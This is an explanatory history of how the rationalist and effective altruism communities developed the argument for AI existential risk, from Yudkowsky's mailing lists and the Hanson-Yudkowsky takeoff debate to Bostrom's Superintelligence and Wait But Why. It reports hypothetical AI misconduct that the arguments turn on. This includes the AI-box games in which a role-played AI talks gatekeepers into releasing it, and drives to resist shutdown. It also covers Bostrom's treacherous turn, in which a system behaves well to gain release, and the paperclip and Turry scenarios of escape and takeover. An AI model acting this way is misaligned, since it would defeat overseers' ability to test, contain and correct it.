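# How effective altruism and the rationalist community spread the case for AI existential risk

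## The two communities and how they overlapped

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. The rationalist community formed around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose writers and readers wanted to reason better. People in these overlapping groups developed and spread the argument that advanced AI could end humanity or permanently cripple it, years before most AI researchers discussed the idea. In October 2026, an Agence France-Presse article in The Standard reported that many in the Trump administration blamed effective altruism for unfounded and exaggerated fears about AI.

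### The rationalist community

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, was at the centre of the older group, the rationalist community. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates two of the group's beginnings to 2000. In February, the first email was sent on SL4, a mailing list about distant technologies such as machines far more intelligent than people. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, was founded in July.

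Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, had spent years on prediction markets, which are betting markets whose prices serve as forecasts. In a short autobiography Hanson recalls that he began blogging at Overcoming Bias in November 2006, about when he became a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The blog was part of that institute at its launch. A notice of 23 November, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), listed Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the people behind it. (Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits.)

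In his statement of purpose, which the notice reproduced, Hanson wrote that people are overconfident and believe what they wish were true. They also tend to think they have already corrected for this when they have not, so reading about a bias does little to correct it. The blog was therefore also meant to discuss outside aids: statistical methods, ways of collecting data, and institutions that discourage bias. A few dozen people wrote for the blog, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, according to Overcoming Bias' *About*.

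Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to his own site, LessWrong, which EA Forum's *LessWrong* dates to the beginning of March. He filled it with the Sequences, a long series of daily posts that attracted a large community, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*. One of his first posts there, *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* (Yudkowsky, 2009), set out the aim by distinguishing epistemic rationality, systematically making one's beliefs more accurate, from instrumental rationality, systematically achieving one's values. Believing in a bookcase that is not there is a failure of epistemic rationality, and he compared such a belief to a map that does not match the territory.

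AI was part of Yudkowsky's reason for doing this. According to a history page on LessWrong, he had turned to AI safety research, made less progress than he wanted, and then decided to teach the reasoning skills the research would need, hoping to find and train more people for it. His readers didn't necessarily share that motive, since they could read the blog for other subjects. The LessWrong Wiki's entry *Overcoming Bias* lists the blog's usual topics as cognitive and evolutionary psychology, microeconomics, statistics and decision theory, with a bit of AI "now and then".

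The rationalist community also produced a training organization, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which Julia Galef and Anna Salamon founded. By July 2012 it was running workshops, and it taught people habits for acting on their better judgement.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism grew from a moral argument about poverty. In 1972, during a famine in Bangladesh, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published an essay titled "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". *Getting Good* (Levov, 2026) quotes its central case, in which a person who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, since muddy clothes are insignificant beside a death. Singer drew from this case the principle that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He argued that distance makes no difference to this duty, so people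 with money to spare owe help to strangers abroad.

That conclusion holds only if the donation works, and a donor, unlike the person at the pond, usually can't see whether it does. According to the *EA Handbook*, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left the hedge fund Bridgewater in 2007 to work on this problem. They had belonged to a group of finance workers who looked for good charities and found little usable data, and other members of the group paid for the two to do the research full time. Their organisation, GiveWell, assessed how much good a charity does per dollar, whereas older ratings had looked at overheads and executive pay. In 2013 Singer told a gathering of effective altruists that one charity with proven effectiveness is enough for the pond argument to hold. Morgan, who reported the talk in *Effective Altruism Summit* (2013), thought GiveWell had found one in the Against Malaria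 Foundation.

Meanwhile, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had calculated that if he lived as modestly as a student throughout his academic career, he could give away roughly £1 million. At about £24 per cure, that would pay for the Fred Hollows Foundation to cure some 42,000 people of blindness. In November 2009 he, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* reports that 64 people joined in the first year and together pledged $21 million.

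MacAskill and Ben Todd then extended the question from donations to careers. In February 2011 they quietly opened High Impact Careers, soon renamed 80,000 Hours, to advise people on which careers do the most good. (Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism* gives October 2011 as the founding date, so the date depends on what counts as the founding.) The two Oxford groups wanted to employ staff, so they needed a single charity and a name for it. Seventeen people voted on the name, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" won on 5 December 2011.

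Nobody planned "effective altruism" as a public label. In March 2012, Kaufman (2012) was still weighing "smart giving", "optimal philanthropy" and "efficient charity" in *A Name for a Movement?*, and he added only in February 2013 that people seemed to have settled on "effective altruism". The phrase predates the vote, and Anthis (2022), in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, traces it to 2003 at the latest. MacAskill later made explicit in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that the term does not describe a fundamental aspect of morality. On that reading, a person can join in without accepting Singer's demanding view of duty.

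### Three terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most disasters, even terrible ones, would cause neither. In *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, Muehlhauser (2013) noted that the worst cases of nuclear war or climate change might cause extinction but would more likely cause "merely catastrophic" damage, from which survivors could rebuild.

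A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field. A chess program that beats every living player does not qualify, because it can only play chess. The word describes only the system's ability, not whether it is conscious or means well.

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can fund either a project that is certain to save 10 lives or one that has a 1 per cent chance of saving 5,000 lives and a 99 per cent chance of saving nobody. The second project has an expected value of 0.01 × 5,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 50 lives, five times that of the first, although it will most likely save nobody.

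### Where the two communities met

Accounts differ on how separate the two communities ever were. Anthis, who took part from 2008, describes effective altruism as the merging, between 2008 and 2012, of at least four groups: the Singularity Institute together with LessWrong, GiveWell and its main donors, the Oxford organisations, and an internet forum named Felicifia. On his account, the rationalists were one of the movement's sources rather than outsiders who joined later to promote a cause. The announcement for a 2016 keynote by Ord and MacAskill gave the more usual starting date of 2009, the year Giving What We Can was founded. Both versions come from participants, and each gives some prominence to the participant's own part of the movement.

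Felicifia was a discussion forum for utilitarians, people who judge actions by the total well-being that results. Seth Baum started it around the end of 2006, and Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper rebuilt it in 2008. Ord, MacAskill, Brian Tomasik and Carl Shulman all posted there. According to EA Forum's *Felicifia*, members were already discussing earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary) and the suffering of wild animals. In January 2010 Anthis, then in high school, asked the forum which careers a utilitarian should consider. Members named three routes: earning to give, direct work and building the movement. 80,000 Hours opened a year later to answer the same question.

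Some people were active on both Felicifia and the rationalist blogs. When Hanson wanted to cut back his blogging in 2012, he brought in Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Shulman as co-authors of Overcoming Bias; Wiblin and Shulman were Felicifia regulars. A short LessWrong post, *Felicifia, a utilitarianism forum*, said that utilitarianism seemed to be a common theme on LessWrong and pointed readers to Felicifia.

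Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area mattered most. Oxford had Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005, where Bostrom studied existential risk and Overcoming Bias began. The Bay Area had MIRI, CFAR and Leverage Research, a research group founded in 2011. GiveWell was also there by the time of an undated Meetup notice for a talk, *Effective Altruism on the Other Side of the Pond, with Holly Morgan*. The notice treats all of these groups as part of one movement.

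Bay Area circles were small enough that several people who later became leading figures attended the same meeting. GiveWell's *Science meta research meeting* (2012) lists Karnofsky alongside Paul Christiano, then a computer science student at Berkeley and later a prominent AI safety researcher, and Dario Amodei, then at Stanford's medical school and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. They met to discuss how academic science works, including the market for laboratory equipment. The meeting notes are evidence that they knew each other, but offer little evidence of their views on AI.

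### The 2013 summit

Leverage Research brought nearly everyone together at the first EA Summit, held in the Bay Area from 30 June to 6 July 2013. Holly Morgan, who had helped to build the Oxford groups, wrote that she was sharing a house with 75 other effective altruists; HuffPost later put attendance at 60. Eight organisations introduced themselves on the first day, including Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and an animal charity, as well as MIRI and CFAR.

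The keynote speakers were the investor Peter Thiel, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky, and Singer, who appeared by Skype. Thiel, who had funded some of the groups present, argued that the world needed new technology more than wider use of existing technology. Morgan asked him why technological progress is good at all, given how many animals it has put into factory farms.

The programme mixed the two communities' interests within single days, so someone who came to hear about malaria nets could also hear a case for worrying about AI. On Tuesday 2 July Karnofsky spoke about GiveWell, Wiblin about how to choose between causes, and Andrew Critch about weighing evidence. Critch used a show of hands to decide how to divide his time, and about twice as many people raised their hands for Bayesian updating, the revision of probabilities as evidence comes in, as for scientific evidence.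 On the same day the AI researcher Steve Omohundro spoke about the "basic rational drives" of intelligent machines and how to prevent harm from them, according to the abstract in Omohundro (2013), *Effective Altruism Summit Talk*.

CFAR taught on three of the seven days. Geoff Anders, who ran Leverage Research, explained the invitation in CFAR's *Helping effective altruists be even more effective*: rationality, he wrote, is an essential part of effective altruism. Morgan added that she had met many people at the summit whose interest in effective altruism began with LessWrong. She was giving an impression and counted nobody, but she came from the Oxford charity side and had no obvious reason to flatter the blog. Yudkowsky was there too. After comparing gifts to a local pet shelter with more ambitious projects, he joked that converting the reachable universe into QALYs "is also cute". (A QALY,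 or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life in full health, a unit that health economists use to compare treatments.)

The organisers advertised the next year's summit on LessWrong, telling readers in *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014) that rationality and reducing existential risk were "more than ever" part of the movement.

### Where they differed

Yudkowsky's definition of instrumental rationality doesn't specify which values to pursue. A person can reason very well in pursuit of money, and LessWrong's stated aim didn't require its readers to give any away. Effective altruists, by contrast, had a shared purpose. Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, described them as people who care equally about others wherever they live, want to do roughly as much good as possible, and will change their donations or careers to do it.

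The two communities therefore attracted different people. Effective altruism drew in donors, followers of Singer, campaigners against factory farming, and admirers of the development economists who test anti-poverty programmes with randomised trials. Many of these members had no prior interest in AI. In 2013 Muehlhauser ranked the movement's causes by apparent size and put poverty first, followed by work on the movement itself, the far future and animal suffering. Poverty also came first in a 2014 survey. Of the 813 respondents who considered themselves members, 71 per cent supported work on global poverty, while 54 per cent supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk" (existential risk). Concern about the future was therefore already common, though respondents could tick several causes and those 54 per cent did not necessarily put it first.

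Even the leaders had not compared positions closely. Karnofsky met with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in January 2014, and the transcript, *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), opens with Yudkowsky saying that most of what he knew of Karnofsky's opinions on existential risk came from the summit. Karnofsky preferred to speak of global catastrophic risks, a wider class that includes disasters humanity would survive, and doubted that it was useful to draw a sharp line between these and existential risks.

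Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser agreed on more than their reputations would suggest. According to the summary in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), all three rejected choosing what to work on by multiplying enormous stakes by tiny probabilities. They disagreed about whether causing additional people to exist is worth at least a tenth as much as saving the same number of people today. If it is, then securing a future with a trillion additional people is worth at least as much as saving 100 billion now, and hardly any charity for the living could compete with even a modest reduction in the risk of extinction. Karnofsky, who distrusted the thought experiments behind such comparisons, was less certain of the answer than Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser.

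## How the argument was worked out on mailing lists and blogs

Fear of intelligent machines is much older than either community. The English novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would eventually replace humans as the dominant form of life, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. In 1950 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, published a paper in a philosophy journal on whether machines can think. Burden (2023) notes in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that the paper was tentative. Turing conceded that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and he defended conjecture because it suggests lines of research. In a lecture the next year he went further and said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

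In a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued that anyone who starts a machine they can't easily stop must be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He compared such machines with the magic in old stories, including one in which a couple wish on a monkey's paw for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

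In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote the passage that later writers quote most. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He did not explain how to ensure that it would be.

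Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the idea in 1993 under the name "singularity" and warned that it might physically wipe out humanity. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, used the same word for a future he welcomed and expected in 2045. The astronomer Martin Rees put both men on or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity with belief in the Rapture. Burden considers this scepticism reasonable, since nobody had yet supported such claims with a formal framework or observations.

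The main ideas were in print by the late 1990s, but mostly in separate works. Good wrote little about what goals his machine would have, and Wiener did not describe an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the people who argued with them joined the two concerns into one argument and spent about fifteen years looking for its weak points.

### From enthusiasm to alarm

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, began as an enthusiast for AI. In 1998 he wrote to the Extropians mailing list, an early transhumanist forum, about a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman* he predicted that it would advance in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow improvement only where people intervened or added computing power. When another member asked what he based this on, he replied that nature contains no self-enhancing intelligences to compare it with, and that he was relying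 mainly on having designed the seed AI himself. The design existed only on paper, so he had very little evidence for the prediction.

Early in 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky started the SL4 mailing list. The name stood for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale he had made up to rank how startling ideas about the future are. Members could start from the idea of superintelligence without first having to defend it.

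Yudkowsky described his reasoning from those years in autobiographical posts on Overcoming Bias in September 2008. He had thought that if some things really are right, a mind far more intelligent than ours would discover them and act on them, and that if nothing is right, there is nothing to lose. Either way, he concluded, somebody should build a superintelligence as soon as possible, preferably before anyone could misuse nanotechnology. The Singularity Institute had the same ambition. According to Timelines Wiki, it stated its purpose in its tax filings from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

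In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky no longer assumed that intelligence would bring goodness. He proposed a system whose main goal was to become more friendly and which would refine its idea of friendliness from experience. In 2004 he proposed a different target, coherent extrapolated volition, under which the system should carry out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", wherever those wishes agree. Burden notes that Yudkowsky left much unanswered, such as how much agreement is enough, and that he meant it as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint.

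Some members of SL4 thought that people could keep a dangerous system sealed off. Yudkowsky responded with a role-play in which he took the part of the AI in a text conversation, and the other player, the gatekeeper, had to refuse to release it. He persuaded two gatekeepers to let the AI out in 2002 and a third, Carl Shulman, in 2005. He kept the conversations private, so nobody else can judge how he did it, and three volunteers from his own circle are a small sample. The games still gave readers a reason to doubt that a human guard could keep such a system contained.

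Yudkowsky, who had once wanted to move quickly, said in the last of his autobiographical posts that his early plans could have destroyed the world if they had worked. By then he believed that a powerful system would be lethal unless its makers had very carefully designed it to share human values. The institute had changed its stated purpose in 2007, though Burden cannot date the change of direction exactly. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

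Yudkowsky presented the new view to academic readers in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. The draft, Yudkowsky (2006), opens with the warning that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". He distinguished philosophical failure, which is trying to build the wrong thing, such as a system that enforces a mistaken political ideal, from technical failure, in which a system does not do what its makers think it does.

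Yudkowsky's example of technical failure was a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise happiness in human faces and then reward them for producing it. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence trained this way might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a system's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's description, but it doesn't resolve the worry that a machine might learn to value the sign of happiness instead of happiness itself.

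### The premises

The argument that came out of these exchanges has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI can exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual field.
2. The gain may be fast, because AI systems can improve AI systems.
3. Intelligence does not fix goals. Almost any level of it can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
4. Most final goals give a system reason to gain resources and to avoid being shut down (instrumental convergence).
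5. Human values are hard to specify, so the goal that people put into a system will probably differ from what they want.
6. The default outcome may therefore be a disaster.

Turing and Good supplied the premise that machines could exceed human ability, and Yudkowsky argued for it in posts reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He argued that evolution built the brain without foresight, and that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors. He added that if a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to produce a technological civilisation, we would be having this discussion at that lower level of intelligence. On this view, humans are roughly the least intelligent creatures that could have produced such a civilisation, and there is no reason to expect a limit on intelligence just above the human level.

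I. J. Good had proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky tried to explain how the feedback would work. In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) he compared it with interest on a bond. If an investor spends the interest, the total gain *y* grows in a straight line, *y = mt*, where *t* is time and *m* is the rate. If the investor reinvests it, growth depends on what has already accumulated, *dy/dt = my*, and the solution is exponential, *y = e^(mt)*. Humans have improved their knowledge and tools with brains that hardly changed, but an AI that rewrote its own methods of thought would also improve its ability to make further improvements. Yudkowsky expected this process either to fizzle out or to run away, like a chain reaction in uranium, which dies out if each fission sets off fewer than one other on average and grows if it sets off more. He thought AI would improve at a steady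 pace that people could follow only if diminishing returns were exactly the right strength.

Extra hardware could be decisive. He imagined a program running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it had already planned, but then took over badly defended computers across the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and each later improvement would run on the larger system.

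One of his readers replied that the equation has no such dividing line, since *m* can take any value. The reader was right about the mathematics. At *m* = 0.07 a year the total doubles about every ten years, and at *m* = 7 it doubles every 36 days, so the equation can't predict speed without an estimate of *m*. *Why AI may not foom*, another objection from within LessWrong, adds that software has limits, because a program that is already 25 per cent efficient can double its efficiency only twice. Yudkowsky knew of cases in which self-improvement had stopped. A compiler that optimises its own code gets slightly faster only once, and Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb, ran out of useful changes. He admitted that nobody could calculate the course of a takeoff, and he kept to the qualitative prediction.

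The **orthogonality** premise, which the younger Yudkowsky had in effect denied, is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any goal. Bostrom gave it its name and standard wording in "The Superintelligent Will", a 2012 article in *Minds and Machines*. By intelligence he meant something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On that definition the premise is fairly modest, since a person can be very good at planning for almost any goal. It leaves open which goals real systems will have, so a critic may accept it and still expect that systems trained on human behaviour will usually end up with roughly human aims.

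**Instrumental convergence.** Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself, since it can't achieve the goal if it no longer exists. He argued that it would also have reason to acquire resources, improve itself and resist changes to its goals. Bostrom credited him as a pioneer and generalised the claim in the 2012 article.

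An off switch doesn't easily solve this. Burden reports that Nate Soares and colleagues later analyzed a system that assigns a value to letting people press its shutdown button. If the value is too low, the system gains by preventing them from pressing it, and if it is too high, by provoking them to. Making the system exactly indifferent to whether the button is pressed also causes problems. All this assumes a system that picks the action with the highest expected value. Burden observes that humans are generally intelligent but don't clearly choose actions this way, and that nobody knows whether a superintelligence would.

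Yudkowsky wrote the most about the difficulty of specifying values, in essays that many readers of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong read before anything else on AI. "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007) describes a device that brings about whatever outcome its owner specifies. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he asks for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes, killing her and throwing her body clear of the building. Each revision of the wish leaves out something else he cares about, and a safe wish would have to include nearly everything he values.

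In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky argued that losing one component of human values can spoil the rest. Without the human dislike of boredom, for example, the future might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever. He went further than Wiener, who had warned people to check a machine's purpose, by claiming that nobody can yet write that purpose down.

Over these years, Yudkowsky and Bostrom put together the argument that disaster is the default outcome. It depends on all of its premises, but on some more than others. If progress is slow, people have time to notice and correct a badly chosen goal, which reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it. If values turn out to be easy to convey, most of the argument fails.

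### The paperclip example

Bostrom introduced the best-known illustration in a 2003 paper, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Suppose a company gives an AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI improves until it plans better than any human, perhaps too quickly for anyone to react. Greater intelligence makes it better at producing paperclips but gives it no reason to find them pointless. Metal, energy and factories would raise output and being turned off would lower it, so the best plan includes acquiring those resources and stopping any engineer who tries to turn it off. Human bodies and farmland also contain usable matter, and the goal doesn't include leaving them alone. The AI eventually turns the Earth into a paperclip factory, even though it doesn't hate people.

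Telling the system to stop after one million paperclips, the obvious repair, does not remove the danger, because the system can never be completely certain that it has made a million. It could have miscounted, or a sensor could be faulty. Each recount makes success slightly more probable, so a system that maximises this probability has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. A designer could instead set a target of 99 per cent certainty, and a sceptic may say that competent engineers would eventually specify the goal safely. Bostrom worried that they might have only one attempt, with a goal far more complicated than paperclips.

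### What Hanson and Yudkowsky predicted

Robin Hanson agreed that machines would one day do most of the world's thinking, but he disputed how fast it would happen and who would gain. He and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, with guest posts by Shulman and the economist James Miller. They debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can take over the world. He thought no sensible investor would believe the plan, and he cited Douglas Engelbart as a historical example. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody.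 Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should be different.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how fast an AI could advance. Yudkowsky expected one AI to leap ahead "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades", which he called "foom". At Jane Street he described the scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson estimated that such a system would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, about sixty doublings, in roughly a week, far more than growth economists or most AI researchers would accept. Yudkowsky called this a misreading. He expected that some years of work would bring the AI to a critical point, after which it would gain two to six orders of magnitude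 before mastering nanotechnology, and then grow further. He added that his argument would hold equally well if foom took two years. Hanson said the world might then have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought keeping it secret for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

Hanson argued from earlier transitions that first movers gain less each time. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. When farming spread, invading farmers supplied only about 20 to 50 per cent of the later population in the regions he cited, because the locals copied them. Western Europe, which industrialised first, had about 18 per cent of the world's people in 1500 and about 4 per cent when he wrote. He expected the next transition to come from emulations, computer copies of scanned human brains, and doubted that the leading project could be much more than a year ahead.

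Yudkowsky thought the origin of human intelligence was the better comparison. AI projects of the time wrote their own code and shared little, like species that don't exchange genes. Even two AIs of the same design would store the concept of an apple in different "languages" if they had learned it separately. An improvement would therefore stay with the AI that made it.

They also argued about whether concentrated power could be acceptable. Yudkowsky said that a system built on coherent extrapolated volition would not impose anyone's personal values, including his own. Hanson replied that many people would still see the attempt to build it as an act of war.

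Hanson thought minds would improve through many small additions. He compared a mind to New York, which has a flawed street plan but gets most of its worth from its contents, so anyone who built a better-planned city elsewhere would have trouble filling it. He had hopes for Cyc, Lenat's later project, in which staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Yudkowsky stressed design, arguing that human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size and have mostly the same areas as a chimpanzee's, yet no number of chimpanzees could match one human scientist. The dispute went back at least to the 1998 Extropians thread, where Yudkowsky's message *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* defended Eurisko's one big insight against a correspondent who cited Cyc.

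Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than their tone suggested. Hanson told the Jane Street audience that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody ought to be working on it. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he claimed to have won on the audience's votes, but added that this probably had little to do with him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

### How the predictions have fared

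*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) scores the pair's incidental predictions one by one. It gives Hanson a slight lead overall but acknowledges that other weightings could produce a tie or a clear Hanson win. Several commenters dispute the scoring, a sign that both men worded their forecasts loosely.

Hanson's view of speed fits the years to 2026 better than Yudkowsky's. AI has improved very quickly, but over years and in public, and no system has gone from obscurity to world power in weeks. However, Yudkowsky expected the decisive jump when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook, and systems have only recently come near that. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of its merged code, and OpenAI reported that its systems could do research tasks of a few days under human direction. Forethought's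 *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term "recursive self-improvement", which it traces to Yudkowsky in 2001, even to arrangements in which humans do almost all the work. In that broad sense, the process has begun. It is still unclear whether it will lead to a sudden jump, and the gradual progress before it is weak evidence either way.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly wrong about how concentrated AI development would be. Several companies in the United States and China have competing systems, and none has shut out the others. Most systems now use the same basic design, the transformer, and improvements to it help with speech, images and text alike, as Hanson's view of standards would suggest. Some commenters reply that companies still train most models from scratch, and that averaging two networks works well only if they started from the same point. Yet the leading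 models come from a few firms that can pay for enormous computing power, which fits neither Yudkowsky's scenario of AI built in a basement nor Hanson's economy of brain emulations. Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before brain emulation, which is about as distant as it was in 2008.

The predictions made in the dispute over small innovations have the most surprising record. Hanson wrote that AI successes come when hardware is cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". That describes 2012 rather well, when the image-recognition network AlexNet beat its rivals largely because it was a big neural network run on graphics chips. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. Nothing since has confirmed this, though nobody has shown it to be impossible. He was right about Cyc, however, since language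 models learn from huge quantities of text and don't need its hand-entered facts. One commenter argues that Hanson's view counted against deep learning altogether, because he expected each skill to need its own engineering.

Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning advanced faster and earlier than he had suggested in his debate with Hanson. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he had already treated the returns on reinvested intelligence as a set of open questions, which is close to what Hanson had been asking for. Paul Christiano later took up Hanson's side of the debate and made a new case for gradual change in 2018. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, even Christiano gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

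### From blog posts to *Superintelligence*

By 2013 anyone who wanted to examine the case had to read hundreds of blog posts, many of them replies to other posts. Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. Burden describes the book as gathering the ideas of the preceding decade, and it soon reached readers far outside philosophy. Bostrom added definitions, endnotes and a neutral vocabulary. He replaced "foom" with "fast takeoff", meaning one that lasts minutes, hours or days, and distinguished it from a moderate takeoff of months or years and a slow one of decades or centuries. He made the question of Friendly AI part of the "control problem".

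Bostrom also restated the dispute over takeoff speed as a formula. In *Superintelligence*, the rate at which intelligence grows equals optimisation power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists improvement). Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linear if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. In these terms, Hanson expected high recalcitrance and Yudkowsky expected low. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but his formula doesn't establish this because nobody had measured recalcitrance.

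Bostrom's chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" assembles the argument. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. Orthogonality implies that its goals need not resemble ours, and instrumental convergence implies that it would probably seek the resources we depend on. Bostrom then adds a reason why testing might not help, which he calls the treacherous turn. While a system with bad goals is weak, its best strategy is to behave well so that it gets released, and it has no reason to stop until it is strong enough to win. Years of good conduct would then be poor evidence of safety, because a harmless system and a patient dangerous one would look alike.

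Much of the rest of the book is about remedies. One group limits what a system can do, by confining it or installing tripwires that shut it down. The other shapes its goals, either by writing down rules or by having the system work out what people would want. Bostrom found weaknesses in all of them and wrote in the preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with coherent extrapolated volition, which he discusses at length, and with a scenario in which an AI orders custom DNA by post to build its first nanotechnology. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people see the village idiot and Einstein as the two ends of the scale of intelligence, when both are nearly at the same point on it. He takes the idea of an intelligence explosion from I. J. Good and the idea of basic AI drives from Steve Omohundro. He uses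 Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double. These are about 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in the industrial era. He also draws on Hanson's work on emulations for much of a chapter about worlds in which no single system wins.

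## How blogs, forums and podcasts spread the argument around 2015

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a difficult book, with fifteen chapters and many endnotes. In the year after it came out, bloggers retold its argument in posts short enough to read in an evening, forum members debated its details, and a podcast host interviewed Bostrom about it. These retellings probably reached many more people than the mailing lists and early blogs had, but they left out some of Bostrom's caveats.

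### Wait But Why

Tim Urban belonged to neither community. He started the blog Wait But Why with Andrew Finn in 2013 (Y Combinator, 2018), and wrote very long posts, illustrated with stick figures, on whatever he had been reading about. The first part of his *The AI Revolution* (2015) came out on 22 January. The second part, which covered the danger from AI, followed later that month (Wait But Why, 2015).

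Urban wrote as a former sceptic. He had found the evil robots in films unrealistic and had wondered why engineers would not build in safeguards or cut the power. He raised these questions in the post and answered them one at a time. He also mapped expert opinion, placing Kurzweil in "Confident Corner" and Yudkowsky on "Anxious Avenue", and told readers he wanted to move them out of the camp of people who prefer to think about other things. He admitted to changing sides himself. Caution seemed obviously right to him until he remembered that a superintelligence might cure death, and that delay could bring the cure too late for him.

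Urban's main illustration is a short story. A fifteen-person company builds Turry, a machine that practises handwriting a thank-you note to customers, with the goal of writing and testing as many notes as it can. Turry improves its own methods and one day asks for samples of casual English. The engineers break a company rule and connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later, gas from microscopic machines kills everyone on Earth within a day, and Turry covers the planet with stacks of notes. Urban then explains that Turry never turned against anyone and only kept pursuing its original goal.

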